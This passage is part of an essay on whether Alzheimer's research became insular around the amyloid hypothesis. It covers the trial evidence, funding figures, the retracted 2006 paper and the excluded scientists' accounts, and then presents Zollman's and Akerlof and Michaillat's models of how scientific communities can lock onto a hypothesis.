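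Defenders reply that amyloid starts to build up long before symptoms appear, perhaps 25 years before according to *Beyond the Cochrane review*, a 2026 assessment of the treatments. On this view, a healthy 70-year-old with plaques might be on course to develop dementia at 90, and might well die of something else first. This is reasonable, but researchers may have to follow people for decades to show that it is wrong.

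Two members of a Colombian family are harder to explain. *Alzheimer's and Related Dementias Research Update* (Hodes, 2024) reports that both inherited a presenilin mutation that causes early Alzheimer's, yet stayed well more than 20 years longer than expected. Each also had a rare protective variant in another gene. Their brains contained plenty of amyloid but unusually little tau in important areas. These cases can still fit the amyloid cascade, since something may have interrupted it after the first step. But if so, the later steps might have been better targets for treatment.

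Experiments on mice made the case for amyloid look stronger than it was. In the 1990s researchers bred mice with a mutated human APP gene, and the mice developed plaques and memory problems. Drugs that removed the amyloid improved the mice's memories, and companies hoped they would also help patients. But the mice's main problem was too much amyloid, because researchers had bred them to have it, so removing it should help them whatever causes Alzheimer's in people. The experiments were therefore weak tests of the hypothesis.

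### How much of the field worked on amyloid

Nobody seems to have published a sound yearly figure for the share of Alzheimer's research grants aimed at amyloid. NIH reports spending by disease, not by hypothesis. Hodes, then director of its National Institute on Aging, counted 461 active trials on Alzheimer's and related dementias that the institute was supporting in 2024. Of these, 67 tested drugs, but he did not say how many of those drugs targeted amyloid.

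The journalist Charles Piller came closest to such a figure in *Blots on a field?* (2022), where he reported that NIH was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mentioned amyloid, roughly half its Alzheimer's budget. But a project can mention amyloid without assuming that it causes the disease. *Alzheimer's II*, a blog post about Piller's article, points out that amyloid and inflammation can each make the other worse, so a project on inflammation may well mention both.

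Drug trials are easier to count because companies have to register them. Jeffrey Cummings and his colleagues have reviewed the registered trials every year since 2016. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) summarises the latest review, as does Cummings's university, UNLV. Guth instead counted the phase 2 and phase 3 trials that companies and universities had completed or stopped since 2010. Phase 2 trials look for signs that a drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in large numbers of patients.

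| What was counted | Period | Share for amyloid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in trials | 2016 | 33% | Alzheimer's Association |
| Drugs in trials | 2024 | 18% | UNLV |
| Drugs in trials | 2026 | 18% or about 20% | UNLV; Alzheimer's Association |
| Finished phase 2 and 3 trials | 2010–2026 | 31% | Guth |
| The 12 largest of those trials | 2010–2026 | 11 of 12 | Guth |
| NIH Alzheimer's money, projects that mention amyloid | 2022 | about half | Piller |

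Amyloid's share of drugs in trials has fallen since 2016 mainly because companies added drugs for other targets. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation counts 93 drugs in trials ten years ago and 158 now. Amyloid drugs went from a third of the total, or about 31, to 18 to 20 per cent, or 28 to 32, so their number hardly changed while the number of other drugs doubled. The Alzheimer's Association gives a smaller overall increase, which would mean that the number of amyloid drugs fell somewhat, but on its figures too, most of the change came from new work on other targets.

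Guth's figures show that the field tested a variety of ideas, but some far more than others. Of his 497 trials, 153 mainly targeted amyloid and 344 did not, yet only 23 tested drugs against tau and 22 tested drugs against inflammation. Large trials cost far more than small ones, so amyloid's share of the money was probably well above its share of the trials. None of these figures covers the 1990s or early 2000s, when critics say the field was most closed.

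### What the excluded scientists said

In June 2019 the health news site STAT published Sharon Begley's *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure for decades*. Begley had interviewed more than two dozen scientists. Those with rival ideas told her that believers in the amyloid hypothesis had for years influenced which papers top journals published and who got grants, tenure and conference talks.

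Ruth Itzhaki, a neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, gave one of the most detailed accounts. In 1991 she found herpes simplex virus in the brains of elderly people who had died with Alzheimer's. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper on the finding before a less prominent one accepted it. In 2004 she applied unsuccessfully to the Alzheimer's Association for a fellowship meant for research that might challenge the prevailing view. One of the four reviewers gave her top scores, but another called the subject "a fringe topic" and a third marked her down because there was no conclusive evidence that the virus played a major role. She also applied every year to speak at the association's international conference, and the organisers accepted her once, for a ten-minute talk.

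The reviewer who asked for conclusive evidence judged a request to pursue a hypothesis by the standard for accepting one. That was fairly clearly the wrong standard for a fellowship created to fund unconventional research. The case also shows how a few people can block an idea without coordinating, because a single hostile review may be enough to prevent funding when money is short.

Others described pressure on their careers. Rachael Neve, who helped discover the link between the APP gene and Alzheimer's, said an NIH official told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her funding. She later left the field. In 2002, when Malú Tansey gave her first university talk as a junior professor, on inflammation, a senior colleague stood up and said inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She shifted most of her work to Parkinson's disease. Nikolaos Robakis said one of his postdoctoral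 researchers switched to a safer subject after seeing a review panel reject Robakis's proposals without discussing them.

These accounts are consistent, but they can't establish how often such things happened. Begley looked for scientists who felt shut out, and NIH rejects most applications, including many about amyloid. Rejected applicants rarely learn whether the reviewers disliked the hypothesis or the project. Begley also published three months after the drug company Biogen had stopped its trials of aducanumab, an antibody that many researchers had high hopes for, so her interviewees were looking back at what seemed a complete failure. Some also had a financial interest. Raymond Tesi, who told her that 90 per cent of all spending in 2015 assumed that removing amyloid was the answer, ran a company developing a rival drug.

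Some of the evidence is stronger than people's recollections. Itzhaki showed Begley documents from her reviews, and two prominent defenders of the amyloid hypothesis answered the charges without disputing that rivals had received little money. Paul Aisen said reviewers had a duty to choose the most promising studies and rejected the idea that more openness would have helped. Dennis Selkoe blamed NIH's small Alzheimer's budget but had "no doubt" that broader research would have brought more progress.

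Begley herself wrote that the amyloid camp was "neither organized nor nefarious", and that its members truly believed concentrating on amyloid was the surest way to find a drug. *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025), a critique of a later book by Piller, also objects to talk of a cabal. The word suggests a plot, but reviewers who sincerely thought the same way could have produced what Begley's sources described without one.

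### The retracted paper of 2006

Plaques match the symptoms poorly, which is a serious problem for the amyloid hypothesis. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* that seemed to solve it by suggesting that another form of amyloid might do the harm. The group studied mice whose memories failed before plaques formed, and reported that the decline coincided with the appearance of a particular oligomer, which they named Aβ*56 after its weight. When they purified it from the mice and injected it into young rats, the rats' memories got worse.

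Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, later noticed signs that someone had altered images in this and other papers by Lesné. Piller made the findings public in *Science* in July 2022, after a six-month investigation by the magazine. *Retraction Note* (2024), in *Nature*, cites splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool in the images, and says the original records could not verify the data. Ashe and five other authors agreed to the retraction, but Lesné did not. In March 2026, another journal retracted a 2011 amyloid study by Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, including Lesné and Ashe, according to Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026). The retraction notice concerns an image apparently copied from the 2006 paper.

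The amyloid hypothesis depended very little on Aβ*56. Hardy and Higgins had proposed the hypothesis fourteen years before the Aβ*56 study, and none of the evidence from families, Down syndrome or Iceland involves this oligomer. BioCentury's *Suspect papers on β-amyloid have little bearing on Alzheimer's therapies* (2022) points out that the amyloid drugs then in development did not rely on it either. Being Patient's *Hyperbole, Misinfo* reports that Ashe also thought that people who called the study central to the hypothesis were misreading it.

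But the paper did influence what people studied. It drew about 2,300 citations, and Piller found that yearly NIH support for work on amyloid oligomers in Alzheimer's rose from almost nothing to $287 million by 2021. The paper can't explain all of that rise, because other laboratories had reported harmful oligomers before 2006 and, by Hodes's account, NIH's whole budget for Alzheimer's and related dementias grew sixfold between 2015 and 2023. It is more worrying that *Nature* took eighteen years to retract such a prominent result, when Rousseau and his colleagues had discredited polywater within a few years.

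### Two antibodies that slowed decline

By 2020 companies had tried to stop amyloid with vaccines, antibodies and drugs that block the enzymes that make it, but patients had barely benefited. Some of the enzyme blockers seemed to harm patients. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Biogen's aducanumab because it cleared amyloid, although its trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients. *Bridging the gaps in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of treatments, reports that few patients received it before it left the market.

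The next two antibodies did better. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported the main lecanemab trial, and *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims et al., 2023) reported the donanemab trial. Both trials enrolled people with mild symptoms whose scans or spinal fluid showed amyloid. The main results below use a scale that rates memory and daily life from 0 to 18, with higher scores for worse dementia.

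| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Slowing of decline | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

If patients decline at a steady rate, those on lecanemab had declined as much after 18 months as those on placebo had after about 13, a delay of roughly five months. The donanemab trial used a different main scale to measure thinking and everyday tasks, and on that scale the drug slowed decline by 22 per cent across all participants. The slowing was greater in people with less tau in their brains, who were presumably at an earlier stage. Most cases of brain swelling caused no symptoms, but a few were serious. The investigators judged three deaths among people on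 donanemab, and one on placebo, to be related to the treatment.

Swelling may also have biased the results a little. A patient who has extra scans or misses a dose because of swelling may guess that she is on the real drug, and the ratings depend partly on interviews with patients and their families. Still, two trials with different antibodies gave similar results, which supports the prediction that removing amyloid slows the disease. But patients kept getting worse after losing most of their plaques, so the results don't show that amyloid explains most of the disease.

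### Whether patients would notice the difference

In April 2026 the medical research network Cochrane published a much less favorable review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, which combined 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. It found that after 18 months the drugs made little or no difference to memory, thinking or the severity of dementia. Brain swelling affected 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The review described the effect on thinking as "trivial" and recommended that future research focus on other mechanisms.

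Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that most of them criticised the design of the review and not the question it asked. Their main complaint is that it mixed lecanemab and donanemab with older drugs that had already failed. A combined result of this kind is an average,

$$\bar{d} = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the effect in each trial and $w_i$ is its weight, which is larger for more precise trials. Suppose that the trials of successful drugs carry 40 per cent of the weight and show a benefit of 0.45 points, and that the rest show none. The average benefit is then 0.18 points, which describes neither group.

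*Beyond the Cochrane review* rightly objects that the drugs tested before 2022 differed widely in how much plaque they removed. Trials of drugs that remove little amyloid can't show what happens when a drug removes a lot, so the review's averages don't support its conclusion that successful removal doesn't help.

A stricter review might still have found the benefit too small. Researchers often say that patients or doctors begin to notice a change on the 18-point scale at about 1 point for mild cognitive problems and 2 points for mild dementia. Lecanemab's benefit of 0.45 points is well below both. Guth cites a finding by Lanctôt and colleagues, that even stopping the disease completely would not reach the usual threshold in mild dementia, as a further reason to doubt the drugs. It is a better reason to doubt the threshold, because the placebo group in the lecanemab trial worsened by only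 1.66 points, and a drug that stopped the decline completely could have gained no more than that.

A drug with a small effect can still be good evidence about a cause. Acid-reducing drugs, for example, showed that acid mattered in ulcers without curing them. Whether amyloid causes the disease is therefore a separate question from whether the drugs are worth their cost, scans and risks. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to offer, has been reconsidering both drugs after their makers appealed, according to Medical Brief.

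### Earlier treatment and other targets

If amyloid does its damage early, drugs that target it should work best in people who have no symptoms yet. In 2023 the first large test of this idea, a trial of the antibody solanezumab in about 1,170 older people with amyloid but normal memories, found no benefit after four and a half years. But solanezumab binds to loose beta-amyloid and doesn't clear plaques, so the trial tested early treatment with a weak drug.

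Another study gave gantenerumab, an antibody that had failed in patients with symptoms, to people with inherited mutations that made them almost certain to develop Alzheimer's. In 2025 the researchers reported on 22 people without symptoms who had taken it longest, for about eight years on average. Their risk of decline was about half that of similar people who had not taken it. Guth calls this the first evidence that treatment before symptoms may delay dementia, but the evidence is weak because the group was tiny, people were not randomly assigned to take the drug or not, and the margin of error included no effect.

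A trial of donanemab in people with normal memories and early signs of the disease in their blood should be much more informative than the older trials. The drug is known to clear plaques, and participants start taking it before they have symptoms, so a clear failure would be difficult to explain away. The results had not been reported by May 2026, when MedBound Times listed them among those to watch.

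Trials of rival explanations have gone no better so far. Results released in 2025 showed that an antiviral drug, whose trial Begley's article had mentioned as a hopeful sign, did not slow decline. Among the 120 patients, about half of whom took a placebo, those on the drug did slightly worse. Later that year Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that might reduce inflammation, had failed in two trials with about 3,800 people. Guth also lists failures of drugs aimed at the immune receptor TREM2, the brain protein progranulin and the protein filamin A, although the drugs reached their targets.

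These failures weaken the claim that the field would have had a good treatment years ago if it had listened to the critics. They don't refute the rival hypotheses, just as the failures of the early antibodies didn't refute the amyloid hypothesis. An antiviral taken at 75 may be too late if the infection did its harm at 60. The filamin drug, simufilam, was also a poor test, because Schrag had found suspect images in the research behind it before he looked at Lesné's papers.

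Research is moving towards combination treatments. In *Key considerations for combination therapy in Alzheimer's clinical trials*, an expert panel expects that antibodies alone probably won't stop the disease and recommends work on inflammation, blood vessels, tau and several other targets. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022) describes growing interest in faults inside nerve cells. Researchers can also test some ideas cheaply with existing drugs, which make up about a third of those in trials, according to *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline* (Cummings, 2025).

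### The case for having backed amyloid

Defenders of the hypothesis blame the early failures on the drugs and the choice of trial participants. Several drugs removed little amyloid. Some trials included people who turned out to have no amyloid in their brains, because amyloid scans were not yet in general use. Most participants had already lost many nerve cells, which no drug could bring back. When researchers later gave a strong antibody to people with mild symptoms and confirmed amyloid, decline slowed. Marshall's experience with ulcers supports this defence, since his antibiotic failed when patients took it without bismuth, even though the bacterial theory was right.

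They also argue that no rival had comparable evidence when the field made its choices. Genetic findings from different families, genes and countries all supported the amyloid hypothesis. Review panels with small budgets had to reject a lot of good work, and NIH spent only $425 million on Alzheimer's in 2012, compared with $2.4 billion in 2019. Once funding grew, other ideas were tested in trials, and none has produced a better drug. On this view, the field backed the best available hypothesis and was broadly right, though progress took longer than it hoped.

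Most of this is persuasive, apart from the use of failed trials. Defenders gave many of their explanations after the trials had failed, and if they blame every failure on a drug that was too weak or given too late, the trials haven't really tested the hypothesis. Guth cites a study of 445 articles that mentioned Hardy and Higgins's paper between 1992 and 2019. The study classed 35 per cent of the mentions as positive, 62 per cent as neutral and very few as sceptical. Neutral citations are normal in science, so the figures don't prove that researchers were credulous, but they give little sign that the failures led to a general rethink.

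Small budgets don't fully excuse the neglect of rival hypotheses either. Itzhaki was asking for only one fellowship, and even a funder that can't support every idea can consider whether another amyloid project would teach it as much as the first serious study of a virus.

### Why drug companies chose amyloid too

Drug companies had their own money and didn't need anyone's permission to study inflammation or infection. If closed journals and grant panels had been the main obstacle, some large company might have gone around them and made a fortune. But Zaven Khachaturian, a former director of Alzheimer's research at the National Institute on Aging, told Beckstrom (2019, *Alzheimer's research*) that every major drug company put money into amyloid.

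One explanation is that the companies found the evidence convincing. They had their own laboratories and scientists, and stood to lose billions if they were wrong. In 2018 Pfizer closed its research on brain diseases instead of moving to a rival theory of Alzheimer's. Pfizer had no loyalty to amyloid but apparently saw no alternative worth funding, although it may have decided that brain diseases were too difficult to treat.

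Begley's sources gave another explanation. Tesi said every company asked the same leading academics what to do and got the same answer. If that is right, the agreement of a dozen companies is much weaker evidence than a dozen independent judgements would be. A veteran company scientist told Begley that managers also had to protect themselves. An executive whose amyloid drug failed could say the best experts had recommended it, whereas one who had backed an unusual approach might lose his job. Daniel Alkon, who was developing a drug to restore connections between nerve cells, said a large company would consider it only if it was superb at stopping amyloid.

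The companies' choice does not prove that insularity had spread. If outsiders' disagreement shows that a field is closed and their agreement shows that it has influenced them, nothing they do could count against insularity. The companies' behaviour after other firms' drugs had failed is better evidence. Guth notes that researchers had published warnings that blocking beta-secretase might harm the brain before companies began the third and fourth large trials of such drugs. He thinks companies kept going because of the investors' money already spent on amyloid and the FDA's willingness to accept amyloid clearance as a sign of benefit. Their persistence looks more like a result of imitation and poor incentives than of fresh judgement, though each firm may also have hoped that its own drug was better.

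The companies' behaviour counts against closure as the main cause, because they did not depend on grant panels and still made the same choice as the academics. It counts less against cohesion, because the two groups shared advisers, mouse models and assumptions. It also suggests that career incentives mattered in companies as well as universities.

Amyloid probably became dominant because of the evidence for it. The genetic findings gave researchers a better reason to work on it than gastroenterologists ever had to ignore bacteria. But the evidence explains much less well why so few trials targeted tau or inflammation, given how closely tau tangles track symptoms.

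Concentrated funding helped keep the field focused on amyloid. APM Reports (2019) traces this narrow focus to the 1970s, when leaders of the new National Institute on Aging told Congress that most mental decline in old age was Alzheimer's disease and that funding would soon bring a cure. Scientists who wanted NIH grants then had to persuade panels drawn from a field that largely agreed about amyloid. After 2015 the budget grew quickly and the range of drugs in trials widened, which suggests that scarce funding had been part of the problem. But a string of amyloid trials failed in the same years, which would have pushed researchers towards other ideas even without the extra money.

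The testimony about careers and the field's closure to other ideas explains some of what is still unexplained, especially how the field treated ideas about infection and inflammation in the 1990s and 2000s. If Begley's sources are right, parts of the American field were locked onto amyloid at that time. The case that the whole field was locked on is weaker, because it tested many other ideas, and the case that it is locked on today is weaker still.

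Even so, Alzheimer's researchers may not have made the same kind of error as the geologists who rejected continental drift and the ulcer specialists who rejected a bacterial cause. Those rejected ideas proved correct, but no rival has yet replaced the amyloid hypothesis. The only approved drugs that slow Alzheimer's disease also came from that hypothesis, which critics wanted the field to abandon. If donanemab turns out to prevent symptoms, amyloid's defenders will have been right about the cause, but that would not settle whether the reviewers in 2004 were right to turn down a study of the herpes virus.

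## Models of how communication and weak evidence produce early agreement

In a mathematical model, a researcher can change how scientists communicate or hire while holding everything else fixed. Nobody can do this with a real field, for example by rerunning the history of Alzheimer's research with the same evidence but less closely connected scientists. Two models are relevant to insularity. In one, scientists give up a good method because they all hear the same unlucky results. In the other, a false hypothesis survives because senior scientists prefer to promote people who believe it.

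### Scientists who share their results

The first model comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, which builds on work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In his introductory example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. The old treatment is already well understood, and further work on it reveals nothing about the new one.

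Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests turn out slightly badly. Each test has a 40 per cent chance of a bad result if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so the chance of two bad results here is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. When all four researchers hear both results, even the most optimistic lowers her estimate of the chance that the new treatment is better from 66 to 46 per cent. They all switch to the old treatment, and since nobody is now testing the new one, no further evidence can change their minds. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56 per cent, and she would have run another test.

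The full model repeats this process with any number of researchers. It works as follows:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence that the new method is better.
2. She spends the round using whichever method she thinks is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours, the people to whom the network connects her.
4. She revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence.
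5. She chooses again. The run ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Everyone knows that the old method succeeds half the time, and that the new one succeeds either slightly more or slightly less often, by an amount $e$. A researcher who sees $s$ successes in $n$ trials of the new method multiplies her odds that it is better by

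$$\left(\frac{0.5+e}{0.5-e}\right)^{2s-n}$$

so her confidence rises if more than half the trials succeed and falls if fewer do. In Zollman's simulations the new method succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round. With so small an advantage, the better method still produces fewer than 500 successes in about 46 per cent of rounds. Each such result lowers a researcher's confidence only a little, but several in a row can make her switch.

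Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each hears from two neighbours. In a wheel, one researcher in the ring also exchanges results with everyone else. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone else. He ran each network 10,000 times at several sizes. The researchers found the better method most often in the cycle, less often in the wheel and least often in the complete network, but they found it much faster in the complete network than in the other two.

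He then tested every possible network of three to six people. Among those with six, density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any single link would split the group in two. The five fastest networks were each missing at most three of the possible links.

Dense networks err more often because unlucky results reach everyone in them at once. After disappointing results for the new method, about four times as many people abandoned it in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable network, which was sparser. There, a few researchers usually did not see those results and kept testing the method, and their later results could lead the others to return to it.

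Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, added a second way to keep a good method from being abandoned, which is to give researchers strong initial opinions. Stubborn researchers keep testing a method after a bad result, so the complete network, in which everyone sees all the data, performs best. But researchers who are both stubborn and poorly connected may disagree indefinitely. Disagreement helps when it lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. Zollman's historical example was Palmer's ulcer study, but hardly anyone was studying bacteria as a cause of ulcers before it appeared, so it can't have ended much research.

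### A worked example with three laboratories

A simpler example shows the same effect without a simulation. Suppose that a new method succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. A laboratory tries the new method ten times and drops it if fewer than half the trials succeed. The chance that it drops the better method is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{10-k}\approx 0.17$$

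Now suppose there are three such laboratories. They can either decide separately or pool their 30 trials and decide together.

| | Chance that a given laboratory drops the new method | Chance that all three drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, 10 trials each | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Pooled, 30 trials | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Pooling helps each laboratory because 30 trials are less likely to mislead than ten, so a scientist who wants to be right has good reason to look at her colleagues' data. But when pooled data are misleading, they mislead every laboratory, so the field is about twenty times as likely to lose the better method altogether as it is when the laboratories keep their data separate. With separate data, however, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one of the three laboratories goes back to the worse method.

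This example leaves out most of Zollman's model. The laboratories decide only once and by a fixed rule, whereas his researchers start with different opinions and revise them round after round. All three laboratories also begin by trying the new method, while in his model some researchers never do. Most importantly, the separate laboratories never talk to each other, so if two drop the method, they can't learn that it worked for the third, and the field gains little from that discovery. Zollman's cycle has few links but still connects everyone, so good results eventually spread through it.

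### When the network stops mattering

Zollman reported that varying the difference between the two methods did not change the ranking of the networks. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) checked this by running his 2007 model with a much wider range of values. It never found the complete network doing better than the cycle, but in most cases the cycle's advantage was too small to detect.

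With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the complete network and the cycle differed by less than two percentage points in how often they found the better method once that method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and the gap disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Large groups also did well in any arrangement. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rate of 50.1 per cent, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network 20. Few fields would accept taking about a hundred times as long to avoid an error that happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

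Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is hard, which is when the methods are nearly equal, there are few researchers and each round brings little data. For example, if each of the three laboratories runs 100 trials instead of ten, the chance that the pooled data mislead them all falls from 10 per cent to well under 0.1 per cent, so they no longer have a good reason to keep their data apart.

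They also point out that advice to share less would be odd, since it applies exactly where good data are already scarce. Fields have better options, such as requiring more evidence before anyone drops a method, or encouraging some people to keep trying methods that look worse. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in some fraction of rounds each researcher tries the method she thinks is worse. The cycle did better than the complete network when that fraction was 5 per cent, but worse when it was 35 per cent. Researchers who explore keep testing the alternative themselves, so they can safely share all their results.

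Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed the assumptions of Zollman's later model instead of its numbers. They altered how it represents a theory's success, how scientists interact and how they assess which theory to work on. The effect of connectedness then varied strikingly across conditions. This is the more serious of the two criticisms, because a historian might be able to estimate how difficult a field's problem was but would find it much harder to say which assumptions described the field.

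Rosenstock and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, a 2008 experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone in which groups searched for high payoffs. The less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. This agrees with the narrower version of Zollman's claim, but volunteers playing a game for an hour or so are very different from a scientific field.

The three historical cases fit the model poorly. In the model, a field loses a good idea by responding too readily to a few bad results. Critics of Alzheimer's research complain of the opposite, that repeated failures of amyloid drugs changed too few minds. Hardly any American geologists tried continental drift, so the field did not give it up after bad luck. The decisive evidence for drift came from people studying magnetism and the sea floor for other reasons, whereas in the model nobody can learn about a method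 without using it. The closest match may be the collapse of Rosenow's theory that streptococci cause ulcers, after which few doctors looked for other bacteria. But nobody has shown that doctors would have kept looking if they had communicated less.

### Scientists who promote people like themselves

*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field already divided between two hypotheses, one of them closer to the truth. Akerlof and Michaillat wanted to test the economist Milton Friedman's claim that a lack of experiments slows the removal of false theories in social science but doesn't prevent it.

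In their model, senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's hypothesis and keep it for life. When a student comes up for tenure, a permanent post, one randomly chosen senior scientist judges her work and either promotes her or ends her career. Those who get tenure train students of their own and eventually retire. A hypothesis spreads when students who hold it are promoted more often than students who hold the rival one.

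The quality of a candidate's work depends on her skill, her luck, and her hypothesis, since a better hypothesis tends to lead to more successful predictions. An unbiased judge would therefore turn down some good candidates and promote some bad ones. Akerlof and Michaillat define the power of a field as the chance that an unbiased judge turns down a candidate who holds the worse hypothesis. Power is high only if tests can expose a false hypothesis and the people who hire take the results into account.

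Without bias, Friedman is right. The better hypothesis always wins in the end, however low the power, though it wins more slowly when power is low. The result changes when judges show homophily, the tendency to favour people who resemble oneself, in this case people who hold the same hypothesis. Let $P$ be the power, $\alpha$ the chance that an unbiased judge turns down a candidate who holds the better hypothesis, and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the bias, which is the same on both sides. A false hypothesis can persist only if

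$$P-\alpha < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The left side measures how well the field distinguishes good work from bad, and the right side grows with the bias. If the condition holds, the outcome depends on how many supporters the better hypothesis has at the start. Writing $d$ for $P-\alpha$, it wins if its share of senior scientists begins above

$$\sigma^*=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{(1-d)\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

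and dies out if it begins below.

Suppose unbiased judges would reject 40 per cent of candidates who hold the better hypothesis and 50 per cent of those who hold the worse one. With a bias of 20 per cent, a hostile judge rejects 48 per cent of the first group and a friendly judge rejects 32 per cent. The difference between the unbiased rates is 0.1, which is less than 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, so the false hypothesis can persist. The better hypothesis needs a starting share of about 22 per cent. The table shows why, and what happens if power rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

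| Senior scientists who hold the better hypothesis | Chance of promotion with the better hypothesis | With the worse one, power 50% | With the worse one, power 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 58% | 46% |
| 22% | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

When only 10 per cent of senior scientists hold the better hypothesis, nine candidates in ten face a judge who holds the worse one. A young scientist is then more likely to be promoted if she holds the worse hypothesis (58 per cent against 54), so the minority shrinks and later candidates who hold the better hypothesis are even more likely to face a judge who disagrees with them. This can happen even if the two sides are equally biased, because the side that is wrong is larger.

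When power rises to 60 per cent, the better hypothesis has the advantage at every level of support, so it will eventually win even if only a tiny minority believes it. Akerlof and Michaillat conclude that once a false hypothesis is entrenched, only an increase in power can dislodge it. Retirements don't help in the model, because the older generation has already chosen its successors. This contradicts the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die. Planck assumed the young would grow up familiar with the new idea, but they won't if nobody who believes it has a job teaching them.

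The claim that only power helps is true if the bias never changes, but the same condition implies that reducing the bias can also end lock-in. In the example, reducing it from 20 to 11 per cent would be enough, as would bringing in enough senior scientists from outside to raise the minority above 22 per cent. Akerlof and Michaillat tested several other changes, such as having committees decide, giving scientists on the better side a stronger bias, or letting them train more students. In each case a false hypothesis could still win.

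### Four cases of low power

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four episodes in which power was low, for one of two reasons. The first was that no good test existed. Copernicus published his sun-centred model in 1543, but it won few converts for almost a century. Astronomers could explain observations that didn't fit the old earth-centred model by adding more small circles to the planets' paths. This became much harder after 1609, when Galileo's telescopes revealed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus. Similarly, leading economists dismissed Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in 1887 that an economy could produce more than people were able and willing to buy. After the Great Depression, few economists called the idea absurd.

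In medicine, good tests sometimes existed but did not affect who became a doctor. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days with similar patients bled later, and found that the death rate was 76 per cent higher among those bled early. A leading textbook still recommended some local bloodletting in 1942. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures suggesting that removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it saved no more cancer patients than smaller operations did. In 1968 surgeons still chose the larger operation in 86 per cent of breast cancer surgery. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981. Young surgeons qualified by showing that they could perform the standard operation, so evidence against it did not affect their promotion.

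These episodes illustrate the model but are weak evidence that it is correct. Akerlof and Michaillat chose episodes in which the better idea eventually won, and they did not measure homophily in any of them. The outcomes are also weak evidence of bias, because strong new evidence would persuade an unbiased field too. Continental drift is ambiguous for the same reason. American opinion changed after the magnetic stripes on the sea floor greatly increased evidential power, as it would have whether or not the field was biased. To tell whether it was, a historian would have to know how young geologists who favoured drift fared in the 1930s compared with equally good ones who didn't.

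The model's least realistic assumption is that scientists never change their minds. Many American geologists changed theirs about continental drift in the 1960s, far too quickly for retirement to explain the shift. If scientists can change their minds, a minority hypothesis can recover without new hires who favor it, and lock-in should be less stable than the model implies. The assumption is more realistic where scientists have built their whole careers on one approach.

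### Separate groups and shared gatekeepers

The two models involve different parts of insularity. In Zollman's, the harm comes from cohesion, because everyone sees the same results and reacts together. In Akerlof and Michaillat's, it comes mostly from closure, because people who hold the dominant hypothesis decide who stays in the field. A field can have either problem without the other. If its members share data freely but hire without regard to hypothesis, the main danger is a shared mistake early, before anyone has collected much evidence. If they rarely talk but all depend on the same few hiring committees, an idea can disappear even though many of them privately find it promising.

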